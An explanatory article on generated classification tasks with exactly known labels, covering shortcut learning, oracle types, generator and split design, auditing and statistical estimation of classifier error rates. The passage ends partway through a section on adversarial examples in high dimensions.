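# Generated Classification Tasks with Known Labels: Checking Learned Classifiers Against an Oracle

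## Why researchers generate tasks whose labels are known exactly

A generated classification task is a set of images that a computer program draws and labels according to its settings. The images are usually simple, such as coloured shapes on a plain background. The designer knows the true label of every image because they wrote the rule that assigns it. Researchers use these tasks mainly to check how often a trained classifier errs and which property of the image it responds to, both of which are hard to determine with certainty from photographs. They also use them to test methods for explaining or improving classifiers.

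### What a test score leaves open

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks. The basic unit of a network, as Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, is an artificial neuron that computes

$$y = f\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big),$$

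where the $x_j$ are the inputs (pixel values, in the first layer), the $w_j$ are adjustable weights, $b$ is an offset and $f$ is a non-linear function. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in images with known labels, and a loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the given label into a number. The gradient of that number shows which small change to each weight would lower it. After many such steps the outputs match the labels, and with luck they also match on images that were not in the training set. Nothing in the procedure tells the network why an image has its label.

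To score a trained classifier, developers hold back some labelled images during training and measure the share on which the classifier's output equals the reference label. A classifier that matches 970 of 1,000 held-out images has an accuracy of 97%. Testing on held-out images guards against giving a high score to a network that has merely memorised its training set. Developers normally pick these images at random from the same collection as the training images, and people or automatic procedures label them.

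Some of those labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models, but on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smaller network ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

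A more thorough count found more problems with the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The new labels reverse the ranking in at least one comparison. On the old labels, the network EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP2-g, a model that also learned from text, by 87.07% to 86.74%. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g leads by 88.99% to 88.23%. The new scoring is more lenient because it counts any valid label as correct, but it is equally lenient to both models.

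More careful annotation would not eliminate label errors entirely. ImageNet photographs typically got their original labels from the search queries that retrieved them, and a picture of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a telephone has no single true label. Volkov and colleagues repeatedly had to revise their class definitions and guidelines during the work because of questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

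### Stars and moons

Even perfect labels would not show which rule a classifier uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small task in which each image contains a star or a moon. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A three-layer, fully connected network trained on these images did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When position no longer depended on shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the images by position rather than shape.

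The network had to combine horizontal and vertical position to apply the location rule, because neither is enough alone. A shape on the right-hand side, for example, may be a star (at the top) or a moon (at the bottom).

A classifier can solve this task by at least three rules. It can use the outline, the location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules work on held-out images drawn in the same way, so scores on those images can't distinguish them. An ordinary test can still expose a plainly bad rule, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Telling the three apart requires images that remove one correlation at a time. If sizes are random, counting pixels no longer works, and if places are random, neither does using location.

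The network arguably made no mistake, since nothing in its training data favoured outline over location. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", meaning that the error exists only relative to what the designer wanted. The result also depends on the type of network. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have relied on location.

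The same thing happens in medicine, where the stakes are higher. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can score well on the disease by learning to detect the drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) handles this with a test set of 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. This works only because someone already suspected the drain and could find enough patients who had one without the other. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites medical multiple-choice benchmarks on which the text alone, without the image, is enough to reach most of the full accuracy.

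### The parts of a generated task

A program draws a red circle, 20 pixels wide, near the top left corner of a grey canvas, using settings for colour, shape, size and position. The program is the *generator*, and each property it can set independently of the others is a *factor*. The designer also chooses a *labelling rule*, which is a function from factors to the label. In this example, the rule labels circles A and squares B, whatever their colour. An *oracle* is anything that returns the true label for any image the generator can draw. For the red circle, it reads the shape setting, applies the rule and returns A.

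Now suppose that nearly all the circles in the training set are red and nearly all the squares are blue. Shape and colour then both predict the label, so each is a *cue*. Shape is the *intended cue*, because the labelling rule depends on it. Colour is a *shortcut*, because it predicts the label in training but the rule does not depend on it. A classifier that labels the red circle A could be relying on either cue, since both point to A. A blue circle is a *conflict image*, because its shape points to A and its colour to B, so the label a classifier gives it can reveal which cue the classifier relies on. The generator can draw as many conflict images as needed.

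Training data may contain a spurious correlation that the classifier never relies on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the word "shortcut" only for a cue that the model does use. To tell whether a suspected cue is a shortcut, it recommends changing the cue while preserving the clinical content of the image. This is laborious with an X-ray, but with a generator it means changing one setting and drawing the image again.

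### The oracle problem

The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where a tester must decide whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", such as a table or a set of hand-calculated values (quoted by Michael Bolton on DevelopSense). For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial, because the output $o$ for an input $i$ is right exactly when $o = i^2$. Most programs have no such formula, and a person must check the outputs one at a time. The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour is called the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues also define an ideal "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, but concede that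 nobody can know it except in "the most trivial cases".

Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Testing* that machine learning makes the problem worse, because developers train a system when they cannot write down the right answers in advance. If a program already recognised collapsed lungs without fail, nobody would need to train a classifier to do it.

Testers have found partial substitutes. They can check a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. If a program returns different values for $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi - x)$, the tester knows it contains a bug without knowing either correct value. Similarly, a tester can alter an image in a way that should not matter and check whether a classifier still gives it the same label. Testers can also compare several implementations of one algorithm. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found 16 faults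 this way in seven implementations of Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Both substitutes detect only inconsistency, so they can miss a classifier that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain, if it does so at every brightness and angle.

A generated task removes the oracle problem because its label is determined before the image is drawn. The generator starts from the settings, applies the labelling rule to get the label, and then draws the image, so nobody has to work out the label from the image, as they would with a photograph. The designer has deliberately built a case where the oracle problem is trivial, but the task is one that nobody needed solved, and exact labels do not show how far its results carry over to real tasks.

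A programming error can still make the oracle wrong. Bolton lists bugs in the checking program among the ways oracles fail. For example, if the drawing code places the red circle outside the canvas, the oracle will still return A for an empty grey square.

### What an oracle can return

Oracles differ in what they return, and this fixes which questions they can answer.

A *label oracle* returns the true label of an image. Researchers can use it to find how often a classifier is wrong and on which images, but it does not show what rule the classifier uses. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by location agreed with the labels on almost every image until the locations changed.

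A *probability oracle* returns the posterior, that is, the probability of each label given the image. This matters when the image does not settle the label. Suppose that a generator draws grey discs, that discs of class A are between 10 and 20 pixels wide, that discs of class B are between 15 and 25, and that within each range all widths are equally likely. If the classes are equally common, a disc 12 pixels wide is certainly an A, while a disc 17 pixels wide is an A with probability one half. A classifier that errs on half of the 17-pixel discs has nothing left to learn about them. The calculation is Bayes' rule,

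$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,\pi_{y'}},$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ among all images and $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability density with which the generator draws image $x$ for that class. With simple distributions the answer is exact. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) does this for 50 classes of points, not images, each class spread around its own centre in a 20-dimensional bell curve.

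In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same calculation to realistic images. They trained one normalizing flow for each class of animal photographs. A normalizing flow is a network that runs in both directions, so it can draw new images and also compute the exact density of any given image. They then froze the flows and used them as the generator. The resulting posteriors are exact for the distribution the flows define, which resembles the photographs but is not identical to them. This probability oracle also gives the score of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best that any classifier could reach, so a researcher can tell whether the remaining errors come from the trained classifier or from ambiguous images.

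A *factor oracle* returns the factors that decide the label. Researchers can use it to check whether a classifier, or someone's explanation of a classifier, has picked out the right property, which was the question in the stars and moons example. For the rule "circles are A", it always returns shape. Rules that combine factors need more care. One such rule is "A if red and a circle, otherwise B", where the only colours are red and blue and the only shapes are circles and squares. For a red square, the deciding factor is shape, since changing the shape turns the label to A and changing the colour does not. For a red circle, changing either one flips the label. For a blue square, no single change does, so the designer must define "decide" beforehand.

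A factor oracle describes the labelling rule, not the classifier, so the comparison still requires evidence of what the classifier does. The rule a model gives when asked is weak evidence. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that a model might give "spirals versus other figures" as its rule but sort the pictures by something else.

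### From Bongard's puzzles to Colored MNIST

These tasks descend from the puzzles that Langenfeld and colleagues study. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 of them in a 1967 book on pattern recognition. Each shows six drawings that fit one concept and six that do not. Bongard's contribution was to ask the solver for the rule that divides them, although more than one rule may divide the same twelve drawings correctly.

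Fleuret and colleagues (2011) built the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, which can generate endless images for its 23 problems. The images are line drawings of random shapes, with texture, shadow and noise left out so that only abstract reasoning would count. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2017) note in *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset* that some of the drawings still contained unintended clues that networks could exploit. They replaced the drawings with rendered checkerboards and randomly placed pawns, which gave them control over difficulty. When asked whether two boards matched, three standard networks of the time scored between 97% and 100% with a fixed camera, and between 50% and 64% when the camera moved around the boards.

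Three later datasets became common reference points. dSprites, which DeepMind released in 2017, contains one image for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, 737,280 in all, so a researcher can vary one factor and keep the others fixed. CLEVR, from the same year, pairs rendered scenes of simple solids with questions. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer, so the dataset records the steps as well as the result. Colored MNIST, from 2019, tints handwritten digits to add a shortcut of known strength. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the training images, and the link between colour and label is reversed in the test images. The digits are scans of real handwriting, so the task is only partly generated, and it inherits the few wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues found in MNIST.

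## Building the generator and the labelling rule

A designer builds a generated task in seven steps: choose the factors and their values, write the labelling rule, decide which combinations of values appear in training, randomise everything else, render the images, split them into training and test sets, and audit the result. A mistake at any step can make the labels impossible to read from the images or let a classifier score well without using the intended cue.

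The running example has two main factors, colour (red, blue or green) and shape (circle, square or triangle), which makes nine combinations. Each image shows one upright shape of random size and position on a grey canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, used a very similar generator with three shapes, four colours and added noise.

### Choosing factors and values

The generator should vary how it draws a value such as "red". If every red shape has the same pixel colour, a classifier may learn only that colour, and test images in the same colour won't reveal the problem. If the classifier has done this, its accuracy will drop when the designer redraws the test images in a slightly different red.

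In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) object that several earlier datasets provide only one tone of red or one cylinder. In their generator, red covers the hues from 345° to 15° on the colour wheel, yellow covers 45° to 75°, green 105° to 135° and blue 225° to 255°. They left gaps between the ranges because a shape at 30°, for example, is orange and has no clear label. The running example uses the same ranges for its three colours.

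DiagViB-6 has six factors: position (nine values), hue (six), lightness (four), scale (five), shape (ten) and texture (five). This gives 54,000 combinations. The shapes are silhouettes of handwritten digits from MNIST, so the value "4" covers many different fours. The generator fills the digit with a patch of texture in the chosen hue, resizes it and places it on a grey background.

For each experiment, Eulig and colleagues select three values of each factor, which gives $3^6 = 729$ combinations. Using the same number of values for every factor lets the designer pair each colour with exactly one shape, and ensures that no factor is harder to classify merely because it has more values. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) also reduce every factor to the number of values in the smallest one. Eulig and colleagues repeat each experiment with five random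 selections of values, because a result for red, blue and green might not hold for yellow, cyan and magenta.

The values must also be visible in the finished image. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten textures that can be told apart within a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, and kept every shape wholly inside the frame. Checking visibility by asking people can mislead. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, had 150 people sort generated images into 18 classes, nine with clean edges and nine that differed from those only in having fuzzy edges. The majority answer matched the generator's label 63% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing, and many of the errors were confusions between clean and fuzzy edges. Networks did not have this difficulty, so the pixels did contain the information needed to assign the labels.

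### One set of images, two tasks

We number the colours red 1, blue 2 and green 3, and the shapes circle 1, square 2 and triangle 3. $X_{ij}$ is an image with colour $i$ and shape $j$. The labelling rule $y = i$ defines a colour task, and $y = j$ defines a shape task on the same images. Each cell below gives the colour-task label followed by the shape-task label.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
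|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Blue** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Green** | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

A blue circle has label 2 in the colour task and label 1 in the shape task. The labelling rule alone decides which factor is the intended cue. Both tasks use the same images, so if a network learns the colour task faster than the shape task, the designer can rule out a difference in images as the reason.

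A rule can also label the combination. Abramov uses 12 classes, one for each pair, with names such as "red-circle". If the designer withholds a pair from training, its label never occurs there. Abramov's network, trained in the ordinary way, never gave the right label for a withheld pair. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) avoids this by having the network give two answers, one for each factor. Both answers then occur in training even if the pair does not.

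The image must determine the label, whatever the labelling rule. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) states this condition formally. The generator is a function $\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{y})$ from settings $\mathbf{y}$ to an image $\mathbf{x}$, and it must be injective, meaning that different settings always give different images.

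dSprites, whose shapes are squares, ellipses and hearts, breaks this condition. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so an image of either one does not determine its orientation over a full turn. A classifier that has to say which of four quarter turns produced a square can't be right more than 25% of the time, however long it trains. The symptom is an accuracy that stops improving well short of 100%, with the errors concentrated on the symmetrical shapes and always a quarter or half turn out.

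Researchers have repaired this in three ways, each with a cost.

- *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) restricts orientation to a quarter turn, which leaves 184,320 of the 737,280 images and discards many hearts whose orientation was never in doubt.
- Scimeca and colleagues merge the labels, so that squares at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° all count as the same orientation. This keeps every image. But no square then has a label of 90° or more, so shape becomes a cue for orientation unless the designer rebalances the set.
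- Uselis and colleagues keep only the hearts, which removes shape as a factor. They also introduce a new set of shapes that have no symmetries.

The designer could rotate the shapes in the running example at random without this trouble, because neither labelling rule depends on orientation. Adding a diamond as a fourth shape would change that, since a diamond is a square turned by 45°.

### Choosing which combinations appear in training

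After fixing the rule, the designer decides how strongly colour and shape are correlated in the training images. Eulig and colleagues define a series of designs for this, and the table applies them to the running example.

| Design | Name in DiagViB-6 | Combinations in training | Combinations in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Zero shortcut opportunities | All nine, equally often | The same nine, in new images |
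| Diagonal | Zero generalization opportunities | Red circle, blue square, green triangle | The other six |
| Diagonal with additions | Compositional | The diagonal and one, two or three others | Combinations left out of training |
| One locked pair | Compositional hybrid | Red circle; squares and triangles in both blue and green | Combinations left out of training |
| Rare exceptions | Frequency-based | All nine, but the six off the diagonal make up only 5%, 10% or 20% of images | The six rare ones |

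In the complete design, colour does not predict shape, so neither task has a shortcut. The diagonal design, which Scimeca and colleagues named after the diagonal of the grid, is the opposite extreme. Every circle is red, every square is blue and every triangle is green, so the two labelling rules give the same label on every training image. The other six combinations are conflict images. The design can also include more factors. If the red circles are also small, the blue squares medium and the green triangles large, then a large red square has label 1 by colour, 2 by shape and 3 by size, and the classifier's answer indicates which cue it used.

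Real data usually fall between these extremes. Eulig and colleagues give the example of school buses, which are always yellow, while cars come in many colours. The design with one locked pair imitates this by making circles always red while squares and triangles vary in colour. A classifier could in principle learn from the squares and triangles that colour does not decide shape, and then classify a blue circle by its shape.

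Every DiagViB-6 design has 43,740 training images, 8,748 validation images and 10,000 test images, so a difference in results can't come from the amount of data. The complete design has 60 training images for each of the 729 combinations of the six factors. The diagonal design allows a third as many combinations, with 180 images each. Only two factors are correlated at a time, and the other four vary freely. Since any factor can be the target and any other the shortcut, there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

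The designer can also set the correlation with a single number. Hermann and Lampinen choose a probability $m$ that a shape has its matching colour and divide the rest evenly among the other colours. With $n$ colours, each non-matching colour then has probability

$$\frac{1-m}{n-1}.$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the diagonal design, and setting $m = 1/n$ (one third in the running example) makes colour and shape unrelated. The design with 5% exceptions has $m = 0.95$, which in DiagViB-6 means about 2,190 conflict images in the training set.

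Uselis and colleagues vary the number of combinations instead. Each of $n$ colours and $n$ shapes appears in exactly $k$ training combinations, so training covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ cells. For $n = 3$ and $k = 2$ that is six cells, as many as the DiagViB-6 design with three additions, but their rule excludes uneven sets that DiagViB-6 allows. DiagViB-6 picks its additions at random and only guarantees that each value of the target factor has at least one unseen partner. In a shape task, red might therefore appear with all three shapes and green with only one. Green would then predict the shape perfectly, while red would be no help.

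The choice of withheld combinations can strongly affect the result. Abramov tested two alternative pairs of withheld combinations. After training with modified labels, the same network recognised 41.9% of the withheld green circles and 0.2% of the withheld blue triangles. If a designer had withheld only one of these combinations, the conclusion would have depended on which one, so it is safer to rotate the withheld combinations and repeat the training.

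Designers can withhold single values as well as combinations from training. Schott and colleagues withhold values either inside or outside the training range. For example, they train on small and large shapes and test on medium ones, or train on small and medium shapes and test on large ones. In the running example, this would test whether a shape classifier classifies correctly at new sizes.

The designer must also decide what to include in the validation images, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Eulig and colleagues give them the same correlations as the training images, to match what a developer who does not know about the shortcut would have. Uselis and colleagues instead choose the best version of each network by its score on the withheld combinations. This deliberately gives the networks the most favourable conditions, but the scores are higher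 than a developer without those images could expect.

### Randomising and rendering the rest

*Nuisance factors* are all the factors other than the intended cue and any deliberate shortcut. In the running example, they are size, position and the exact shade within each colour range. The generator must draw them from the same distribution for every label, which is harder than it sounds.

For example, if every shape is 20 pixels wide, the square covers 400 pixels, the circle about 314 and an equilateral triangle about 173. A classifier could then sort the shapes by counting coloured pixels, as the one trained on stars and moons could have done. In the running example, the generator avoids this by picking each shape's area at random between 200 and 400 pixels and scaling the shape to fit. At an area of 400 pixels, the square is 20 pixels wide, the circle 22.6 and the triangle 30.4, and their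 outlines also differ in length. No scaling removes every difference between two shapes, so the designer has to decide which differences are part of "shape" and which are unwanted clues.

Because the triangle has a larger extent, position would help to predict the label if the generator placed each shape anywhere that it fits. The centre of a circle could come within 12 pixels of the top edge, but a triangle of the same area needs about 18. A shape centred 13 pixels from the top could then be a circle or a square of any size, but only a small triangle. The running example therefore uses the widest margin for all shapes, placing every centre between 18 and 46 pixels from the left and top edges. This also keeps every shape entirely inside the canvas.

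Other clues come from the drawing code and do not appear in any list of settings. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *25 years of CNNs*, found several in the line drawings of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet from 1989 and GoogLeNet from 2014, on 20,000 images per class. Both failed at most problems that require comparing shapes, but did surprisingly well on three. In one of the three, on which LeNet scored 76%, each image contains two pairs of identical shapes, and the class depends on whether the shapes are the same distance apart in both pairs.

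Stabinger and colleagues tested whether LeNet was comparing shapes by redrawing the images with four identical shapes. This made the pairs impossible to identify, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 75%. The network must have used some pattern that the drawing procedure left in the images, although the test does not show which one.

In another problem, the network has to tell copied shapes from mirrored ones. LeNet scored 98% on it and GoogLeNet 50%. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that image size explained the gap, because LeNet received 64 by 64 pixel images and GoogLeNet received 224 by 224. When they trained LeNet on 128 by 128 images, its accuracy also fell to 50%. Drawing the shapes at low resolution had apparently left artifacts that differed between the classes. A designer therefore needs to check the images at the resolution the network will receive, since artifacts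 may give away the label at one size but not at another.

### Splitting the images

A random split of the finished images can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. dSprites contains every shape at 32 by 32 positions, so most images have four neighbours that differ only by one step left, right, up or down. If the designer assigns 80% of the images to training at random, the chance that all four neighbours of a test image end up in the test set is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Nearly every test image then has a near-copy in training, and a classifier that copies the label of the closest training image will do well. The designer can expose such a classifier by withholding a whole block of positions instead, which makes its accuracy drop.

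When training and test images are drawn independently from the same generator, some test images will resemble training images by chance. The test score is still a valid measure of how the classifier performs on further images from that generator, but it is misleading as evidence about new positions or new scenes.

The danger is greatest in sets that contain near-copies by design. Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of background settings, such as the places and sizes of the shapes, and rendered each set once for every one of their 18 classes. Such matched images are valuable for testing because two images can differ only in the target factor. But a random split would scatter the 18 versions of each scene across the training and test sets.

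The solution is to put all images of a scene in the same split, as Sultan, Sultan and colleagues (2026) do in *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover*. The rover is designed for a NASA high-school competition, and its camera has to recognise markers on a board. The team had no camera recordings, so they generated 2,400 images in 600 scene groups. Each group has one board position, background and lighting, and contains one image for each of four labels: red circle, blue square, green triangle and no target. The team assigned 300 whole groups to training, 100 to validation and the remaining 200 to two test sets, one of which has new backgrounds and stronger distortions.

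Grouping also ensures that a classifier using only the scene would be right exactly a quarter of the time, because every scene appears once with each label. Independent random draws achieve that balance only approximately. However, grouping makes the four images of a scene statistically dependent, so Sultan and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole groups.

The three markers are the diagonal of the running example, where each shape has its own colour. If the "no target" images were all blank boards, colour alone would solve the task. Sultan and colleagues therefore made some of them show one of the six wrong pairs, such as a blue circle. They also matched the areas of the three marker shapes to remove size as a clue. Two trained classifiers each scored 82% on the ordinary test set, but correctly rejected only 34 of the 100 images without a target. They each got 294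 of the 300 real markers right, so testing on markers alone would have given a score of 98%. The team acknowledges that the design still can't establish whether a classifier recognises shape independently of colour, because no label stands for a shape in more than one colour.

### Auditing the finished task

Before using the images, the designer should look for duplicates and run two tests with classifiers. Comparing a hash, or fingerprint, of each image file is an easy way to find exact duplicates. Sultan and colleagues use hashes to confirm that all their images are unique, and they publish each image's settings so that others can repeat the checks. Lovering and Pavlick report one duplicate in one of their sets.

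The first classifier receives only the nuisance factors and should score at chance, which is one third in the running example if the labels are equally common. The designer can run this test in two ways, which detect different errors. One way is to train a simple classifier on the recorded settings for size, position and shade. This would reveal the triangles' wider margin, but not a trace left by the drawing code, because the settings don't record such traces. The other is to remove the intended cue from the images and train the real network on them, as Stabinger and colleagues did with their identical shapes. For the shape task, the designer runs the generator as usual, with its separate settings for each label, but has it draw a circle every time. In a diagonal design, the designer must also give all the shapes the same colour, because colour there is a deliberate shortcut that predicts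 the label perfectly.

"At chance" needs a margin. On 3,000 test images, the accuracy of a guessing classifier has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23}{3000}} \approx 0.9\%,$$

so anything between about 31.6% and 35.1% is unremarkable. The margin holds for a single evaluation only. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez recorded the best of 120 evaluations on 1,000 images with two classes, and calculated by simulation that pure guessing would then reach about 54% instead of 50%. A designer who reports the best of many scores could mistake that for a hidden clue.

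The second classifier trains on all nine combinations and should score close to 100%, or close to the Bayes-optimal score if the designer deliberately made some labels uncertain. In DiagViB-6, the network ResNet18 reached at least 99% on five of the six factors in the complete design, but only 62% on texture. A low score can mean that the images do not determine the label or that the network failed to learn it, and trying other networks helps to distinguish the two. A wider network, Wide ResNet50-2, reached 86% on texture, so the images contain much more information about texture than ResNet18 extracted. When a later experiment adds a shortcut to the texture task, the drop in ResNet18's score has to be measured from 62%.

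## Measuring how often a classifier disagrees with the oracle

After auditing the task, the designer trains a network on it and compares the network's answers with the oracle's. The *disagreement rate* is the probability that the two differ on a new image from the generator:

$$\varepsilon = P_{x \sim G}\big[f(x) \neq o(x)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, $o(x)$ is the oracle's label, and $G$ is the distribution from which the generator draws images. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity the generalisation error, as opposed to the test error, which is the share of wrong answers on one particular set of images. The lowest possible rate is zero, unless some images are ambiguous.

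### Estimating the rate

To estimate $\varepsilon$, the designer draws $n$ new images and divides the number of disagreements by $n$. The standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

For a network with a true disagreement rate of 2%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.44 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.044 with 100,000. Using a hundred times as many images makes the estimate ten times as precise.

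By generating more test images, the designer can estimate how often the classifier disagrees with the oracle as precisely as they like. The images must be new, because an estimate from images used to choose the network will tend to be too low. With photographs, a larger test set does not remove the effect of wrong labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to err on 3% of the images, however many there are.

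### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose that the network agrees with the oracle on all 3,000 test images. Its disagreement rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$, the probability of $n$ agreements in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-\varepsilon) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

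For small $\varepsilon$, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is approximately $-\varepsilon$, so the bound is about $3/n$. With 3,000 images that is 0.1%. A network with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. For 99% confidence the bound is $4.6/n$, or 0.15%.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so it does not apply directly to images grouped by scene, like the rover team's.

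### One bad combination among 729

A classifier can have a low average disagreement rate and still fail on every image of one kind. For example, one DiagViB-6 experiment has 729 combinations. If these are equally common, and a network is wrong on every image of one combination and right on all others, its disagreement rate is $1/729$, or 0.14%, and its accuracy is 99.86%.

The probability that 1,000 random images include none from the bad combination is

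$$\left(\frac{728}{729}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.25,$$

so one designer in four would see a perfect score. With 3,000 images the probability falls to 1.6%. Most of the other designers would see only one or two errors in their 1,000 images, which is too few to tell a systematic failure from occasional mistakes. They would need to draw more images of the combinations where the errors occurred.

### Choosing the test images

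*Random sampling* from $G$ estimates the overall rate directly, but it covers the combinations unevenly. With 729 equally common combinations, it takes about 5,200 images on average for each to appear at least once. A random test set of 10,000 images, the size used in DiagViB-6, would contain about 14 images per combination. Classifying all 14 correctly would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 19% on that combination.

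*Equal sampling* means drawing the same number of images from every combination. With 300 images each, or 218,700 in all, a combination with no observed errors has a 95% upper bound of 1% on its error rate. But each of the 729 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so as many as 36 could be too low on average. For all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the designer must replace the 3 in $3/n$ with $\ln(729/0.05) \approx 9.6$. This raises each bound to 3.2%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 960 images per combination.

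*Full enumeration* means testing every image the generator can draw, which gives the exact disagreement rate. This is possible with dSprites but not in the running example, where size, position and shade vary continuously. The designer can still enumerate the example's nine combinations of colour and shape, but has to sample images within each.

The number of combinations multiplies with every factor, and ten factors with ten values each give ten billion. Software testers deal with this by covering every combination of a few factors at a time, since experience shows that nearly all failures involve only a few interacting components. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply this idea to training and test data. The $t$-way coverage of a dataset $D$ is

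$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ factor values that appear in $D$, and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid ones. Six factors with three values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 135 in total. Eighteen well-chosen images are enough to cover all 135. However, those images include only 18 of the 729 full combinations, so they would probably miss a failure confined to one of them.

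Cody and colleagues also tested whether new pairs of values are harder for a network. They trained it on upright MNIST digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and a visual grouping computed by a second network. At a rotation of 15°, accuracy was 96% on the 9,839 images whose pairs had all occurred in training, and 81% on the 161 images with at least one new pair. The second group is so small that it barely affects the overall accuracy of 95%. But the result depends on the choice of factors. In early experiments without the visual grouping, coverage and error were unrelated. A generator at least provides a list of the factors that produced the images.

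### Errors that random sampling almost never finds

Even a large sample from every combination can miss errors that are rare within a combination. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied such errors in a simple task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points of the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The generator draws 500 normally distributed numbers and rescales them so that the point lies on one of the spheres. The oracle labels a point by measuring its distance from the centre.

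A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the $3/n$ rule, its disagreement rate was below about 1 in 6.7 million.

They then searched for errors deliberately. They started from a correctly classified point and repeatedly moved it a small distance in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length, so its true label never changed. They found errors easily this way. The average distance from a random starting point on the inner sphere to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail are called *adversarial examples*.

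#### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains this. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere on which a classifier errs. Among all error regions of size $\mu$, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, a round patch centred on a pole. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a cap covering 1% starts at a height of only 0.10, so most points are close to its edge.

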